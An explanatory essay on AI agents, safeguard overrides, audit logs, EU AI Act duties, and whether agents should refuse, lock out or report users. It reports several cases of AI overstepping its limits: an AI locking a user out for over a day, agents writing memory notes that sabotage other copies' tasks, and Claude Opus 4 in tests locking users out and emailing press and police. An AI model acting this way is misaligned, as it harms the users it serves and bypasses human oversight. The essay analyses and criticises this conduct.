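Hospitals have used logged overrides for years. Many restrict which patient records each member of staff can open, but a doctor treating an unconscious stranger can't wait for an administrator to grant access. Hospital systems therefore offer emergency access, often called "breaking the glass". The doctor typically sees a warning and enters a reason, and the record opens at once. The system logs who opened it and when, and someone can check afterwards whether the reason was genuine. In the United States, federal security rules for health data require an emergency access procedure, activity logs, and regular reviews of those logs.

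Reviewing access afterwards makes sense here because a delay could kill the patient, while an unjustified look at a record is harmful but usually less serious. The possibility of a review also discourages staff from looking up their neighbours. For a branch on a shared server, waiting for the owner to answer normally does little harm compared with a mistaken deletion, and a later review can identify who approved the deletion but cannot restore the work. Emergency access would suit the rarer case where a branch contains a leaked password and its owner is asleep.

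Later review also works only if emergencies are rare. Røstad and Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system in 2006 and found that staff used the exception routinely. The system logged everything, but the log offered little protection because there were too many entries for anyone to audit for misuse.

Agents could easily produce so many routine approvals that a dangerous one is hard to spot. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex brought three actions back to the user, and a colleague could carefully review overrides of those. If users had personally approved all 720 requests, the colleague would have to find any dangerous approval among hundreds of routine ones.

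### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for logging and human oversight, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. An agent that tidies a repository would not normally count as high-risk. One that ranks job applicants would, and overriding its safeguards could affect people who don't know about the override.

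The Act divides the duties between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for something other than a personal activity. If a company builds a hiring product on another developer's model, that company is normally the product's provider, and an employer that uses the product is a deployer.

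Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the copy of the text in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The article doesn't name overrides, but an override that lets a blocked action go ahead will often be relevant to a risk, so leaving it out of the logs would be hard to justify. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

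Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. "Override" here means a person overruling the system. That power belongs to whoever has the job of overseeing the system, who may not be the user waiting for the result. So even if a block counts as an output that a person may override, as a user might argue, that user may not be the one entitled to override it.

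The deployer chooses the overseers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise;
- suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk as the Act defines it;
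- immediately report a serious incident, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The authority requirement matters most for overrides. An employer that lets any recruiter lift a block, without deciding who is responsible, would struggle to show that it had assigned oversight to anyone.

The duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems connected with regulated products under Annex I. The regulation didn't change what these four articles require. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards,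 but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### When companies must report an incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Losing a week's work on a branch would almost certainly not qualify.

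A separate code of practice, published in July 2025, covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act has required these developers to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the code sets out a way to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The table gives the deadline for a first report.

| | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models, code of practice |
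|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must normally report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did. The time limit runs from when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that spends a week deciding whether an override caused the harm may use up time the provider needs. The first report can be incomplete. Under the code, developers must then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved,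 and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay, and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Quickly rewriting the classifier's rules after a harmful override, for example, might make it impossible to establish why the original block failed to prevent the harm.

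Sources give different dates for when Article 73 takes effect. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, whereas Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates as for the other high-risk rules. The amendment postponed three sections of the Act, and Article 73 isn't in any of them, which explains the earlier date. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, though, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. Providers therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until those rules take effect.

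Reports usually go to the national authority where the incident happened. Under the amended Act, they go to the EU's AI Office if the same company developed both the model and the high-risk system built on it, with some exceptions. If OpenAI sold its own hiring agent, it would generally report to the AI Office, while a customer that built one on OpenAI's model would report to the national authority. The European Union also gave the AI Office power to make the companies it supervises retain data and to fine them for supplying incorrect information, so they have another reason not to rely on an agent's own summary.

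All these duties fall on providers and deployers. The Act doesn't require an agent to decide whether an incident is serious or to contact an authority. If an employer's agent emailed a regulator about a suspected incident, the employer would still have to make its own report.

### What the agent should do itself

An agent can do a lot without contacting anyone outside the conversation. It should first tell the user plainly what happened, for example, "The safeguard blocked the command, so all three branches are still on the server." "I ran into some issues with the cleanup" would leave the user unsure whether the branches still exist. If the agent has already deleted something, it should say so at the start of the message, before any explanation of why the deletion seemed reasonable.

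The agent should also leave the work in a safe state, which doesn't always mean undoing it. If a monitor stops the task after the agent has deleted two of three branches, the agent shouldn't delete the third to finish the job. It also shouldn't restore the first two without asking, because that would be another change to a server that other people use. It can list the two deleted branches with their last saved versions and let someone with authority decide.

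Stopping halfway can be dangerous, as when an agent has moved half of a customer database to a new format and neither the old program nor the new one can read it. The agent may need permission for one more step that makes the data usable again. It's better to save a copy first and divide the work into steps after which it's safe to stop, because the agent can't clean up if a monitor stops the whole conversation. The agent can't explain the stop to the user in that case either, so the operator's product must be able to do so.

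Alerting the operator is reasonable when the operator has provided a way to do it and said what it is for, such as a form for reporting suspected security problems. If a user repeatedly tries to have a colleague's branch deleted, the agent can refuse and point the user to the branch's owner. The agent doesn't need to decide whether the user is malicious, because the safeguard can log each attempt and a person at the company can judge the pattern. Logging every attempt is also fairer to users, since it treats their blocked actions alike regardless of how much the agent suspects them.

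### Refusals that harm the user

Some agents have done more than refuse. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, by the blogger hadad (2026), describes an AI that locked someone out of their company's AI system for more than 24 hours. Another example is an agent that writes notes into its memory to stop other copies of itself from finishing the task. hadad calls these destructive refusals and argues that an agent should stop and tell the user, and never act against them, except perhaps in very extreme cases.

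The most convincing argument against letting an agent lock out suspicious users is about security. An attacker who knows that the agent does this can plant a file or send an email that makes an innocent user look guilty, and the agent will then lock that user out. If the agent only refused the task, the same trick would delay that one task, but a lockout could shut down a business.

False alarms lead to the same conclusion even without an attacker. If an agent locked the user out after every flag, and dangerous actions were as rare as in the earlier example, about five in six lockouts would be for harmless actions. In a hypothetical case from hadad, an agent doing routine maintenance at a hospital locks doctors out of the patient records. The doctors might struggle to regain access by explaining the emergency, because developers train models to resist compelling stories, which people also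 use to get around refusals.

hadad also worries about what such behaviour teaches a model. If training rewards it for sabotaging users it disapproves of, the habit may spread to situations that its designers never intended. That is plausible but harder to establish, and hadad offers no experiment to support it. The claim that destructive refusals barely affect real criminals, who can run the agent in an isolated environment, is probably true of skilled ones. A careless criminal might still lose access, though a company could achieve that by closing the account after a person had reviewed it.

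Refusing can also cause harm, as the half-converted database shows, so the test is whether the agent sets out to make the user worse off, not just whether it acts. If the agent stops and says so, the user can still find another way or appeal to someone else, which they can't do if it changes their password.

### Reporting users to others

OpenAI and Anthropic both have people, not the model, decide whether to report a user. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when it detects a ChatGPT user planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. At that time it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

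Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should give high priority to not undermining human oversight, but this doesn't mean doing whatever individual users want. Claude can object, propose something else, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. It can also report a concern through a channel approved by a principal with the authority to approve it. Anthropic thinks that reporting severe wrongdoing to outsiders without permission might be acceptable in principle once Claude had exhausted the other options. In practice, it wants Claude to rule this out for now because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

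Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described tests in which the model had command-line access, was told to take initiative and encountered serious wrongdoing by its users. It often took drastic action, including locking users out and emailing the press and the police. The situations were artificial and the model is now old, but the tests show that a general instruction to be proactive can be enough to produce both a destructive refusal and an unauthorised report.

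The main objection to reporting by agents is privacy. A coding agent may see passwords and customer data, and an agent that sorts email sees messages from people who never agreed to that. A report would expose this material to strangers, perhaps because of a misunderstanding. Someone researching a crime for a novel, or a security specialist testing their own company's defences, can look guilty from a few files. If an agent reported every flagged action, most of its reports could be about harmless actions. A more selective agent would make fewer mistakes, but it would still be judging from incomplete evidence, and the user would have no chance to explain before it reported them.

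People would also stop trusting the agent with anything sensitive. They might avoid asking about an illness or a legal problem, or move to a product with fewer safeguards. Review by the company reduces the number of mistaken reports, but its staff still read private conversations. Some customers choose an arrangement without data retention so that nobody can read theirs.

For now, it makes more sense for an agent to refuse, and for the developer's reviewers to decide whether anyone else should know. A human assistant who learns of a planned attack can ask a few questions, consult a lawyer and be held responsible for a false accusation. An agent that has read half a conversation can do little of this. There is still a serious argument for letting the agent report, because it may be the only witness, and many people would expect a human assistant in that position to call the police. Anthropic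 concedes that its rule can require Claude to depart from what an exemplary professional would do.

An accidental or unauthorised deletion in a repository is far from that threshold. If the user approves deleting a colleague's branch and the agent declines, the user, the colleague and perhaps the team lead need to know. The agent can offer to write to the colleague. If the user says no, anyone at the company with reason to check can still find the attempt in the safeguard's log.
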